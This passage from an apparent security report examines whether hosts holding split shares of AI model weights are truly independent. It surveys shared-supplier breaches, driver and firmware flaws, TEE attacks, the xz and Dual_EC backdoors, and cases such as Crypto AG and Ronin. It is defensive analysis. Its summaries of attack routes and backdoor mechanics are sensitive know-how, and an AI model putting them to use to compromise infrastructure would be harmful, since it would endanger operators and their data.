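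A hypervisor divides one physical machine among several customers. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read all of the customers' data in memory, unless the data is in a TEE. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 32 clusters at 25 AI cloud companies. At some, they broke out of their own part of a shared server and took full control of the server. In one case, they used one of their accounts to run code in another account they owned. They used only configuration mistakes and publicly known flaws, some of which had been public for more than three years. Frontier developers usually avoid this risk by renting whole machines.

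Data can also stay on a disk after a customer leaves. In September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that a flaw in its Containers service could have exposed data left on disks by earlier customers. An owner that moves a share to a new server therefore has to make sure the old disk is blank.

Firmware is the software built into a computer's chips and circuit boards. Cloud companies update it remotely on thousands of servers, so someone who can send a malicious update could plant spyware on both of the owner's servers. Putting the servers in different regions does little to prevent this, but it does limit physical access, since a technician in Virginia can't open a machine in Frankfurt.

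### How one stolen key opened mail at 22 organisations

A single secret stolen from an identity service can be enough to impersonate its users. When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft issues a token with a digital signature, and the mail servers admit anyone whose token has a valid signature. In 2023 Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to make tokens in other people's names.

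Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but hadn't done so. The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but it worked for company and government accounts too. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) says this happened because the mail system's developers assumed that a software library checked which type of account a key was for. The library didn't, and the developers hadn't added the check themselves.

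The hackers known as Storm-0558 could get into essentially any account on Microsoft's business mail service, anywhere in the world, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks. Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The organisations had their own administrators and passwords, but the hackers didn't need to steal any of those passwords.

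The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did, through an alert it had set up using a log that Microsoft offered only to customers with a more expensive licence. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, and when the board finished its review in March 2024, the company still didn't know. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation involving a file saved after a system crash, but it later admitted that it had never found such a file containing the key.

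Storm-0558 is known to have read email, where an owner would not keep a share. However, the board notes that Wiz found the key could sign tokens for many other kinds of application.

A flaw discovered two years later would have been more useful to someone stealing weights. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how Mollema could use a token from his own test account to act as the top administrator of almost any other Microsoft customer. He could then have given himself access to everything that customer kept in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after he reported it and detected no abuse. Mollema thinks the attack probably couldn't have crossed into Microsoft's separate national clouds, because they use their own signing keys.

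### Whether one organisation can build independent servers

Renting from several cloud companies removes the shared identity service, but the owner may still have an administrator's password at each. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) ask how a single organisation can build servers that fail independently. In their example, a developer splits users' secret keys among servers at different clouds but administers all of them, so a thief who steals the developer's login details can recover every key.

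They think it is better for other organisations to run the servers, but this takes a lot of coordination. Even Meta at first needed months to bring a new advertiser into an MPC system for measuring the effect of ads.

Their alternative lets users check what the servers are running. The developer publishes its code and installs a small fixed program in a TEE on each server. The fixed program accepts new code only if the developer has signed it, and runs that code in a sandbox so that it can't interfere with the fixed program. The TEE also gives users cryptographic proof of what is running. A log that nobody can edit or delete from records a fingerprint of every version, so users can compare the running code with the published code. In the conference version of their paper, Dauterman and colleagues suggest using the public logs that already record website certificates. In another version, each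 TEE keeps its own copy of the log.

They tested a prototype on AWS, with one server computing its part of a jointly produced digital signature.

| How the code ran | Time | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normally | 10.2 ms | – |
| In the sandbox | 14.9 ms | 46.1% |
| In the sandbox and a TEE | 15.8 ms | 54.9% |

Most of the delay comes from the sandbox, and a 55% increase is small compared with the slowdown from MPC. But the TEE in this test had two processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. An 8-terabyte share is 2,000 times larger than that, and computing on it would require AI chips, which the test didn't include.

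The design still requires users to trust the makers of the TEEs, so Dauterman and colleagues recommend using different types of hardware. They also don't claim to protect against bugs or hidden backdoors in the published code. A developer, or a thief with its signing key, could send a malicious update, and users might notice only afterwards. Noticing afterwards is often good enough for website certificates, which the issuer can revoke, but it is too late for leaked weights. The developer can give up the ability to send updates, but then it can't repair security flaws.

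For model weights, this approach mainly limits what the owner's administrators can do on the servers. If one cloud company houses all the TEEs, its staff still have physical access to every share. A thief who breaks into the owner's systems may also find a complete copy of the model there.

### What separate accounts still achieve

Many attackers steal one customer's password or find an access key that an employee has left in the wrong place, without ever reaching the cloud company's own systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year*, reports a warning from the monitoring company Datadog that AI is making long-lived credentials more dangerous. If different employees manage the two accounts that hold the shares, and neither can enter the other's account, a careless employee exposes only one share.

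Suppose each account has a 2% chance per year of being broken into this way, independently of the others, and the cloud has a 0.5% chance per year of a failure that exposes every account. An owner that keeps the whole model in one account has about a 2.5% chance of losing it in a year. Splitting the model between two accounts reduces the chance to 0.54%. Adding a third account, so that all three shares are needed to reconstruct the model, reduces it only to 0.50%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the cloud.

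Separate accounts help protect against ordinary thieves and single mistakes, but not against the cloud company or a government that can give it orders.

### Different companies with the same suppliers

An owner that moves one share to a second company no longer depends on a single cloud's keys and staff. But if neither company has the unusual skills needed to run an MPC server, both could easily hire the same specialist. Dauterman and colleagues describe a similar problem with Blockdaemon, which runs computers for many organisations that take part in shared ledgers. An intruder at Blockdaemon might gain control of a significant fraction of a ledger's computers, even though they belong to different organisations on paper.

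Companies that administer other organizations' computer systems are attractive targets because they have logins at many clients. In 2018, US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with helping to break into such companies, whose clients were in at least 12 countries. Reuters later identified eight of the companies, including IBM, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Fujitsu.

Login suppliers pose the same risk. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the security industry links Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, whose SecurID devices produced login codes for tens of millions of people. The next table lists more recent cases.

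| Supplier | What the intruders used | Clients affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaseya, remote-management software, 2021 | A flaw in software that IT firms use to manage their clients' computers | About 60 IT firms and up to 1,500 of their clients |
| Okta, login service, 2022 | The computer of a support contractor's employee | 366 possibly exposed, 2 confirmed |
| Okta, 2023 | Its customer-support system | Files from 134 clients; intruders took over login sessions at 5 |
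| BeyondTrust, remote-support software, 2024 | A stolen access key | 17, including the US Treasury |

In most of these cases the intruders reached only a small fraction of the supplier's clients. That is little reassurance to the owner of the weights, because a thief needs to reach only the clients that hold shares and can target them deliberately.

In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) list nine platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. They later added NVIDIA's Brev, where an intrusion may have exposed the keys to customers' machines. Brev rents out AI chips from several clouds, so a model owner could have servers at two clouds but reach both through Brev.

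A security contractor can also be a shared route into the hosts if its software can run commands on every machine it monitors. A host can reduce the danger by having one of its own employees approve each supplier session on the server that holds the share, although the employee may struggle to tell a real repair from a theft.

An administrator who copies a share at one host and later takes a job at another could also end up with two shares, unless the owner has replaced the shares in the meantime.

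If several hosts use AI agents from one developer to run their servers, those agents are also a shared insider. A fault in the underlying model, or an intruder at its developer, could affect all of those hosts at once.

### Landlords and maintenance crews

Many cloud companies rent some of their space, power and cooling from colocation companies, whose customers keep their machines in locked cages or rooms. Two hosts can therefore be in the same building, with the same guards and electricians. The colocation company's staff may also replace parts or cables when a customer asks.

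Sometimes several companies are between the building's owner and the customer. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* describes a site in Ward County, Texas, that the cloud company Nscale leases from Ionic Digital. Nscale plans to install about 104,000 NVIDIA chips there to provide computing for Microsoft. A share stored with Microsoft could therefore be on a machine that Nscale operates in Ionic's building. Such leases usually make the tenant responsible for maintenance, so Ionic's staff may have little reason to enter the computer rooms.

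Attackers can also get in through a landlord's computer systems. In February 2023, Bloomberg reported that hackers had obtained logins for the customer-support websites of two large Asian data-centre companies, GDS and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. The theft affected about 2,000 customers, and the hackers had entered the accounts of at least five. Both landlords said the stolen logins posed no risk to customers' computer systems. But customers often use such websites to register visitors and request repairs, so a stolen login might help an intruder get into the building.

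Disk encryption protects a share if someone steals the drive, but the share is usually readable in memory while the host computes on it. A technician working on the running machine therefore has a better chance of copying the share than someone who steals the drive.

### What an auditor could check

An owner could hire an auditor to check whether the hosts are really independent. The auditor would look for any person or company with access to more than one host, and could identify some of them from public information.

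| Check | What outsiders can see | What the hosts would have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficial ownership: who ultimately owns or controls the host | Large shareholders of listed companies, and some national registers | Private investors, loans and side agreements |
| Subprocessor list: outside firms that handle customers' data | The list, if the host publishes it | Suppliers missing from the list, and the suppliers' own contractors |
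| Administrator roster | Almost nothing | Everyone who can reach the share, and who employs them |
| Building leases | Often the address, and some of the networks connected there | The landlord, the maintenance firms and who has keys |
| Break-glass accounts: emergency logins that bypass normal approval | Nothing | Who can use them, and whether using one sets off an alarm |
| Update keys | Whether two hosts' updates have signatures from the same key, if the updates are public | Who can use the signing key |

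Public information about who owns and operates hosts has large gaps. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a federal register, which wasn't open to the public anyway. Cloud companies publish subprocessor lists mainly to comply with privacy law, so the lists may leave out a firm that never handles personal data but can restart every server.

The owner can also test some claims about location by measuring how long messages take to travel between hosts. If one host claims to be in Frankfurt and the other in Zurich, a round trip of 0.02 milliseconds would be far too short for the distance between them. A long delay doesn't prove that the hosts are far apart, because hosts in the same room can add one.

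Proof from a TEE lets an outsider check what code a server is running, but not who owns the building or manages the staff. Dauterman and colleagues found the same limit at companies that split cryptocurrency keys among several secure devices. A single company installs and maintains all the devices, and its customers can't verify that it has set them up as it claims.

Administrator rosters are probably the most useful item on the list and the hardest for outsiders to obtain. Hosts won't want to give each other their staff's names, but an auditor could compare the lists in confidence. The comparison should include contractors and use identity documents, since one person may have a different username at each host. To test break-glass accounts, the auditor could watch a host's employee use one and check that the owner receives an alert.

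An audit can quickly go out of date. In 2020, Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks and gave an Affirmed engineer a corporate login. According to Microsoft, Storm-0558 had already broken into the engineer's computer and used it to enter Microsoft's network in 2021. Microsoft suspects a link to the stolen signing key but has no specific evidence of one. An owner would want to be told before a host is sold, changes contractors or moves a server, and to replace the shares if the change gives one party access to too many of them.

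The auditor shouldn't have logins of its own at the hosts, because then it would be another supplier with access to every share.

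## Shared chips, firmware and software

Two hosts can have different owners, landlords, staff and suppliers and still run the same NVIDIA driver. An intruder who knows of a flaw in that driver can break into both hosts, copy both shares and rebuild the weights without anyone at either company colluding. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### How a shared flaw changes the odds

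Suppose each of two hosts has a probability p of being compromised in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, both are compromised with probability p². Now let β be the fraction of one host's compromises whose cause also opens the other. The probability that both are compromised is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second is the chance that two separate causes open the two hosts in the same year. This is the beta factor model, which assumes that a shared cause always disables every component in the group. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, considers it useful when data on shared failures are scarce. The table uses p = 5% and assumes that the thief needs every host's share.

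| β | Both of two hosts | All of three hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 0.5 | 2.56% | 2.50% |

An owner that keeps the whole model at one such host has a 5% chance of losing it each year. Splitting the model between two hosts cuts that risk by a factor of 20 if β is 0, but only by about half if β is 0.5. Once β reaches 0.1, adding a third host hardly reduces the risk further, as was the case with a third account at the same cloud.

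Nobody has published a measurement of β for cloud hosts, but nuclear plants have recorded shared failures for decades. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists estimates of how often a failure in a pair of similar components disabled both. This happened in 4.7% of failure events recorded from 1980 to 1995, and in 1.75% of those recorded from 1995 to 2005. An event that disables both components counts as a failure of each, so these figures imply a β of roughly 3% to 9%. β is probably higher for a deliberate attack, because pumps and generators fail by accident, while a thief who needs two shares looks for a flaw that both hosts have.

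Cloud companies could narrow the range by sharing records of past intrusions and their causes. If investigators examined 60 intrusions at one host and found that none of the causes would have let an attacker into the other, β would probably be below 5%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such intrusions. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly concludes that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high.

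Comparing software inventories would give an answer sooner. Each host could record the versions of its drivers, firmware and other software each day, and an auditor could count how many serious flaws were unpatched at both hosts at the same time.

### Accelerators, drivers and containers

The operating system controls an AI chip through a driver, which has deep access to the machine. On 30 September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its graphics-chip drivers and rated 63 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026).

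Attackers have already used such flaws against a large AI cloud. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud announced that intruders had exploited NVIDIA drivers to break into containers, which are isolated packages of software, at its site in Gwangju. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* identifies the site as South Korea's National AI Data Center. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the intruders also reached a hypervisor and installed malware. NHN hasn't confirmed any theft of personal data. It also hasn't named the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether the September fixes would have stopped the attack.

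If two hosts had the same flaw, an intruder could use it to read both shares in memory. Even if the owner rents whole machines, an intruder who gets limited access some other way could use the driver to gain full control.

Attackers can also exploit hardware faults. Rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Researchers at the University of Toronto used this effect in an attack called GPUBreach. They took control of a graphics card's memory, then used bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take over the server (The Hacker News, 2026). They told NVIDIA in November 2025 and later informed Google, AWS and Microsoft (CyberInsider). The researchers demonstrated the attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory (heise online, *GPUBreach*). The chips that run frontier models use a different type of memory, and the demonstration doesn't show that the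 attack works on them.

The tools that connect containers to these chips are another shared layer. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, that let a malicious container take full control of its host machine. An attacker could then have reached other customers' data, including their AI models. NVIDIA released a fix in July 2025. Çıtak (2025) reports Wiz's estimate that about 37% of cloud environments were susceptible. The chance that two randomly chosen environments were both susceptible was therefore about 14%, and it was probably higher for two AI clouds, since most of them depend on NVIDIA's tools.

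### Processors and TEEs

An owner might ask each host to keep its share in a TEE so that the host's staff can't read it. In October 2025, Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* showed that a person with physical access to the machine could defeat this protection by placing a small device between a memory chip and its slot. Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically, so repeated data can produce recognisable patterns, and the researchers extracted secret keys from recorded memory traffic.

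The TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes and works against the latest TEEs from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker also needs control of the operating system. Weeks earlier, two attacks on older memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, used equipment costing between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its product isn't designed to stop physical attacks of this type, and SecurityWeek reports that AMD takes the same position. Owners therefore can't expect an ordinary software update to fix the problem.

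TEE.fail doesn't compromise every host at once, because a thief who wanted two shares would have to tamper with a machine at each host. The attack is more dangerous when the owner has split only the decryption key among several keyservers. A thief who extracted the signing key from one processor could make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine TEE, and every keyserver might then send it their part of the decryption key. The keyservers could prevent this by also checking that the request came from a particular machine in a guarded building.

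Dauterman and colleagues recommended using several makes of TEE to reduce this kind of risk. That would have helped little here, because all three companies' products were vulnerable.

### Management controllers

Most servers contain a second, small computer called a baseboard management controller. Technicians use it to restart the server or reinstall its operating system remotely, even when the main system has crashed. Many manufacturers buy the controller's firmware from the same company, AMI.

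In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in this firmware, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker bypass the login. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium lists AMD, Arm, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the firmware's users, and The Hacker News (2025) names affected machines from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack. Two hosts that bought servers from competing manufacturers could therefore have had the same flaw.

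A management controller works outside the operating system and has full access to the server's resources, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. An intruder who reached the controllers at two hosts could have taken over both servers without logging in to either operating system. Careful hosts put the controllers on a separate network, so an intruder would have had to get into that network first.

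AMI released a fix on 11 March, but server makers had to build it into their own updates, and operators had to take machines out of service to install it. On 25 June CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were using. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

### Operating systems

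Nearly all AI servers run Linux, which includes thousands of components written by outsiders. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust before adding the backdoor.

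The backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands on an affected server. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used forms of Linux, but not their main releases, and the distributors withdrew it within days. If Freund had missed it, the key's holder could eventually have entered many otherwise unrelated hosts that ran an affected form of Linux.

A host that deliberately ran an older release would have escaped for longer. But delaying all updates leaves publicly known flaws open, so an owner would want one host to delay new features while both install security fixes immediately.

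### The MPC program

All the hosts have to agree on how to represent numbers and on which messages to send in what order. The easiest way to ensure this is to run the same program on every host. An intruder who can take over one host through a flaw in that program can probably take over the others the same way.

A flaw in the protocol code can be worse, because it may let one host learn the whole secret. In August 2023 the security company Fireblocks disclosed a set of such flaws, called BitForge, in cryptocurrency wallets that split a signing key among several parties. The affected programs left out a necessary check or handled failed signatures wrongly, so an attacker who controlled one party could learn the rest of the key from the other party's responses. The flaws affected more than 15 wallet providers, and Coinbase, Zengo and Binance fixed their products.

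A protocol's secrecy proof doesn't cover mistakes like these in the code. If weights are split among hosts, a similar mistake could let a thief steal them by breaking into one host instead of t, even if the hosts' systems had nothing else in common.

### Whether AI makes joint break-ins likelier

AI can now find flaws in software that experts have examined for decades. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in every major operating system, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Anthropic gave the model to large software and cloud companies first, so they could start fixing the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

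If defenders find the flaws first and repair them quickly, faster discovery lowers the risk for all hosts. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose one host installs the fix after five days and the other after 20. An attacker who needs two weeks to develop a working attack can get into only the slower host. With AI, the attacker might be ready the next day, while both hosts are still vulnerable. Faster attacks therefore increase β as well as p, most of all for firmware, where fixes arrive slowly and require downtime.

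If a thief needs both shares, the owner needs only one host to disconnect its server as soon as the flaw becomes public. In a t-of-n scheme, n − t + 1 hosts have to disconnect in time, or two in a two-of-three scheme. The model is unavailable until they reconnect, but no thief can collect enough shares through that flaw in the meantime. This doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about.

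### What separately written programs have in common

An owner could ask the hosts to run different software so that a single flaw is less likely to compromise them all. Engineers have tested a related idea, N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. After passing 200 tests, each program ran on the same million random inputs.

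Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

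Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, blamed the result on a casual programming process and "classroom programmers". He and his former students also argued that 200 tests were too few. They cited their own experiment, in which the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

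Knight and Leveson argued more convincingly than their critics that separately written programs do not fail independently, but they never claimed that diversity was useless. Groups of three of their programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. Better training and stable specifications also greatly reduced joint failures in later research cited by Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*.

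AI has made extra versions of a program easier to produce, but these versions also share mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 AI-written programs in three languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected. There were 158 pairs in which the programs came from different coding agents and both had failures, and in 87 of these pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

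Random tests may understate this danger for split weights, because an attacker searches for the rare input that breaks both programs. Majority voting doesn't help, because correcting a wrong answer doesn't recover a stolen share. An owner could instead have AI write many versions of the MPC program and choose two with no known failures in common. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to test whether AI-written programs fail together more often than chance predicts.

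Independently written programs can also share a mistake in their settings. Ethereum's computers run several such programs, which all follow the same protocol. In February 2025, an upgrade split one of Ethereum's test networks because three of these programs had the same wrong contract address.

### Different chips for different hosts

Frontier models already run on more than one kind of chip. Anthropic uses NVIDIA's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and some clouds also rent out AMD chips. An owner could therefore put one share on Trainium at Amazon, one on AMD chips at Oracle and one on NVIDIA chips at CoreWeave. A flaw in NVIDIA's driver would then expose only one share.

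TSMC in Taiwan still manufactures nearly all of these chips, and most of the servers run Linux. In nuclear plants, supposedly different machines have failed through a part they shared. According to the NRC, the packing that seals a pump's shaft failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 1998.

Using different chips would also slow the model. If one host takes 10 seconds to compute its part of a token and another takes 25, the customer waits at least 25 seconds for that token. Most published MPC systems for graphics chips use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, so someone would have to rewrite and tune them for other makers' chips.

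The arithmetic is also poorly suited to AI chips, because hosts often work modulo 2^64 while the fastest parts of the chips multiply much smaller numbers. A chip that works with 8-bit pieces needs 36 small multiplications for one 64-bit product. But whole-number arithmetic gives exactly the same result on every chip, so hosts avoid the rounding differences that occur when ordinary models move between chips.

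Running the hosts on different chips requires new code, and bugs in that code can cancel the benefit. Suppose the hosts start with p = 5% and β = 0.5, and switching to different chips reduces β to 0.1 but raises p to 7% because the new software is less tested. The yearly chance of losing both shares falls from 2.56% to 1.10%. If β instead starts at 0.1, and the switch halves β but doubles p, the chance rises from 0.70% to 1.40%.

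The owner can choose hosts that use different server management firmware and different families of Linux with almost no loss of speed, since neither affects the MPC arithmetic. Those choices would have limited the damage from the AMI flaw or a backdoor like the one in xz, without rewriting the MPC program for a new chip.

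## Past cases of independent parties that were not independent

An owner can compare the hosts' software, chips and suppliers, but the comparison is of little use if the hosts aren't what they appear to be. Customers of other security products have been wrong about this, in one case for fifty years. None of the known cases involves shares of model weights. Three concern encryption products whose buyers didn't know who else could read their messages. Two concern cryptocurrency bridges, which divide control over money among several servers, much as an owner would split a model among hosts.

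### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. Switzerland's neutrality helped it appear independent of foreign intelligence services. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reports that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly agreed in June 1970 to buy the company for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates and don't require a registered owner. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

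The NSA had already designed the inner workings of Crypto AG's 1967 model. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. The agencies later agreed that the rigged algorithms had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as mistakes.

Swiss investigators came close to discovering the truth about Crypto AG several times, according to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research told the federal police that German and American agencies owned the company and had it weaken its machines. The army's signals office didn't obtain a suitable machine to examine until 1982. In 1983 the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

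The police investigated the company again in 1994, after Iran had held one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. They questioned Bühler and 20 other current and former employees and board members, but only two could describe any tampering. They traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, and gave up in 1995. The head of Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since autumn 1993, but he and the one or two colleagues who also knew didn't tell their ministers.

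The BND sold its half of Crypto AG to the CIA for $17 million in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The public saw proof only in February 2020, after journalists obtained internal CIA and BND histories of the operation. An auditor working for a customer is unlikely to have done better than the Swiss police, who had more power to demand answers.

### Dual_EC, RSA and Juniper

A government agency, a software company and a testing laboratory all failed to catch a serious flaw in Dual_EC, a random-number generator that the NSA supplied. Buyers of security software often rely on an agency to set the standard, a company to write the program and a laboratory to test it, and they expect at least one of the three to catch such a flaw.

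Programs use such generators to make secret keys. Dual_EC starts from a secret number s and two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. The point sQ is Q added to itself s times. The generator outputs most of the first coordinate of sQ and uses the first coordinate of sP as its next secret number. There is no known practical way to compute s from sQ.

But whoever chose the points may know a number d for which P = dQ. That person can compute

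d·(sQ) = s·(dQ) = sP,

which gives the next secret number and therefore all later output. The generator withholds 2 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, but this leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try.

The US standards agency, NIST, published Dual_EC in a standard in 2006. Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, says in the presentation *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it. The standard mentioned the NSA's co-authors only in its acknowledgements. It also included a way to choose the points that would prove nobody knew d, but apparently no one ever used it. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recommended that NIST make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

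In 2004, the security company RSA made Dual_EC the default in its BSAFE software. *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reports, citing two people familiar with the contract, that the NSA paid RSA $10 million to do so. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to include a generator it knew was flawed. The NSA could still have paid RSA without telling it about the flaw, and several current and former employees told Menn that officials had presented Dual_EC as a secure advance.

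Two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible backdoor in 2007. RSA still kept Dual_EC as the default until September 2013, according to Princeton's CITP, a technology-policy centre. By then, news reports based on Edward Snowden's documents had strongly implied that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and NIST had told people to stop using the generator. The NSA has never confirmed that it knows d.

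Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, added Dual_EC to its NetScreen devices in 2008 and chose its own Q. Companies and government agencies used these devices to encrypt connections between offices. CyberScoop reports that Juniper told congressional investigators a customer had asked for Dual_EC, but wouldn't name the customer. Former Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had required Dual_EC for some contracts.

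In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with their own. Anyone who knew the matching d could then decrypt many of the connections. Bloomberg attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. If the NSA knew the d for Juniper's original Q, the intruders had taken over its backdoor by changing little more than one constant. If a government required the owner of split weights to keep a secret way of rebuilding them, intruders could take that over too.

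Juniper said in 2013 that a second generator scrambled Dual_EC's output before use. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found that a programming mistake had stopped the second generator from ever running (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018). The laboratory that certified the product missed the mistake. No outside test could have revealed the new Q, because the output still looked random. Juniper found the change by reviewing its own code in December 2015, more than three years after it was made.

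### ANOM

The FBI could read every message sent on ANOM phones, although the criminals who bought them thought that only the sender and the recipient could. The bureau explained this in an affidavit that a federal court in San Diego unsealed in June 2021. An informant had offered the FBI the system in 2018, while he was still developing it, after the bureau shut down Phantom Secure, another seller of encrypted phones. The FBI paid him $120,000 plus about $60,000 in expenses.

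Together they built in a master key that went out with each message, unseen by the users. Phones outside the United States also sent a hidden copy of each message to a server abroad. From October 2019 a European country copied the server's contents under a court order and passed them to the FBI three times a week.

The informant first gave the phones to distributors he knew from the trade, who sold them without knowing who was behind them. About 12,000 phones eventually reached users in more than 100 countries. In March 2021 an anonymous blogger warned that the phones were contacting servers in countries that share intelligence. The police ended the operation themselves on 8 June 2021, after collecting 27 million messages, and announced more than 800 arrests.

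A company that supplied the MPC program to every host could use the same method. Its program could encrypt each share and send a copy to the supplier, while the hosts believed they held the only copies. A limit on outgoing traffic might stop 8-terabyte shares from leaving this way, unless the supplier also controlled the limit.

### Ronin

Ronin is a blockchain built for the game *Axie Infinity*. Its bridge let players move money to and from Ethereum, and paid out only if five of nine validators signed. Sky Mavis, the company that made the game, ran four of the validators. The Axie DAO, a nominally separate organisation, ran a fifth.

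In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, the DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Attackers later tricked a Sky Mavis employee and got into the company's systems, where they took control of its four validators and used the DAO's permission to get the fifth signature.

On 23 March 2022, attackers withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, together worth about $620 million. Both withdrawals were visible on a public blockchain, but Sky Mavis didn't notice them for six days, until a user complained that he couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

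Two organisations had always been enough to meet the signing threshold, and the leftover permission reduced that number to one. Sky Mavis later required eight signatures. Under that rule, the thieves would have needed three more signatures than they had, but any two validators going offline could stop all withdrawals.

### Multichain

Multichain's design was closer to split weights because it used MPC. The company, which launched as Anyswap in 2020, ran bridges between many blockchains. It said its servers formed an MPC network in which each server held a share of the signing keys and no machine ever held a whole key.

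In May 2023 some transfers stalled, and the team admitted it couldn't reach its chief executive, known as Zhaojun. On 6 July more than $125 million left the bridges without explanation. The team announced on 14 July that Chinese police had taken Zhaojun from his home on 21 May, along with his computers, phones and hardware wallets. It also revealed that the MPC servers ran in his personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could access.

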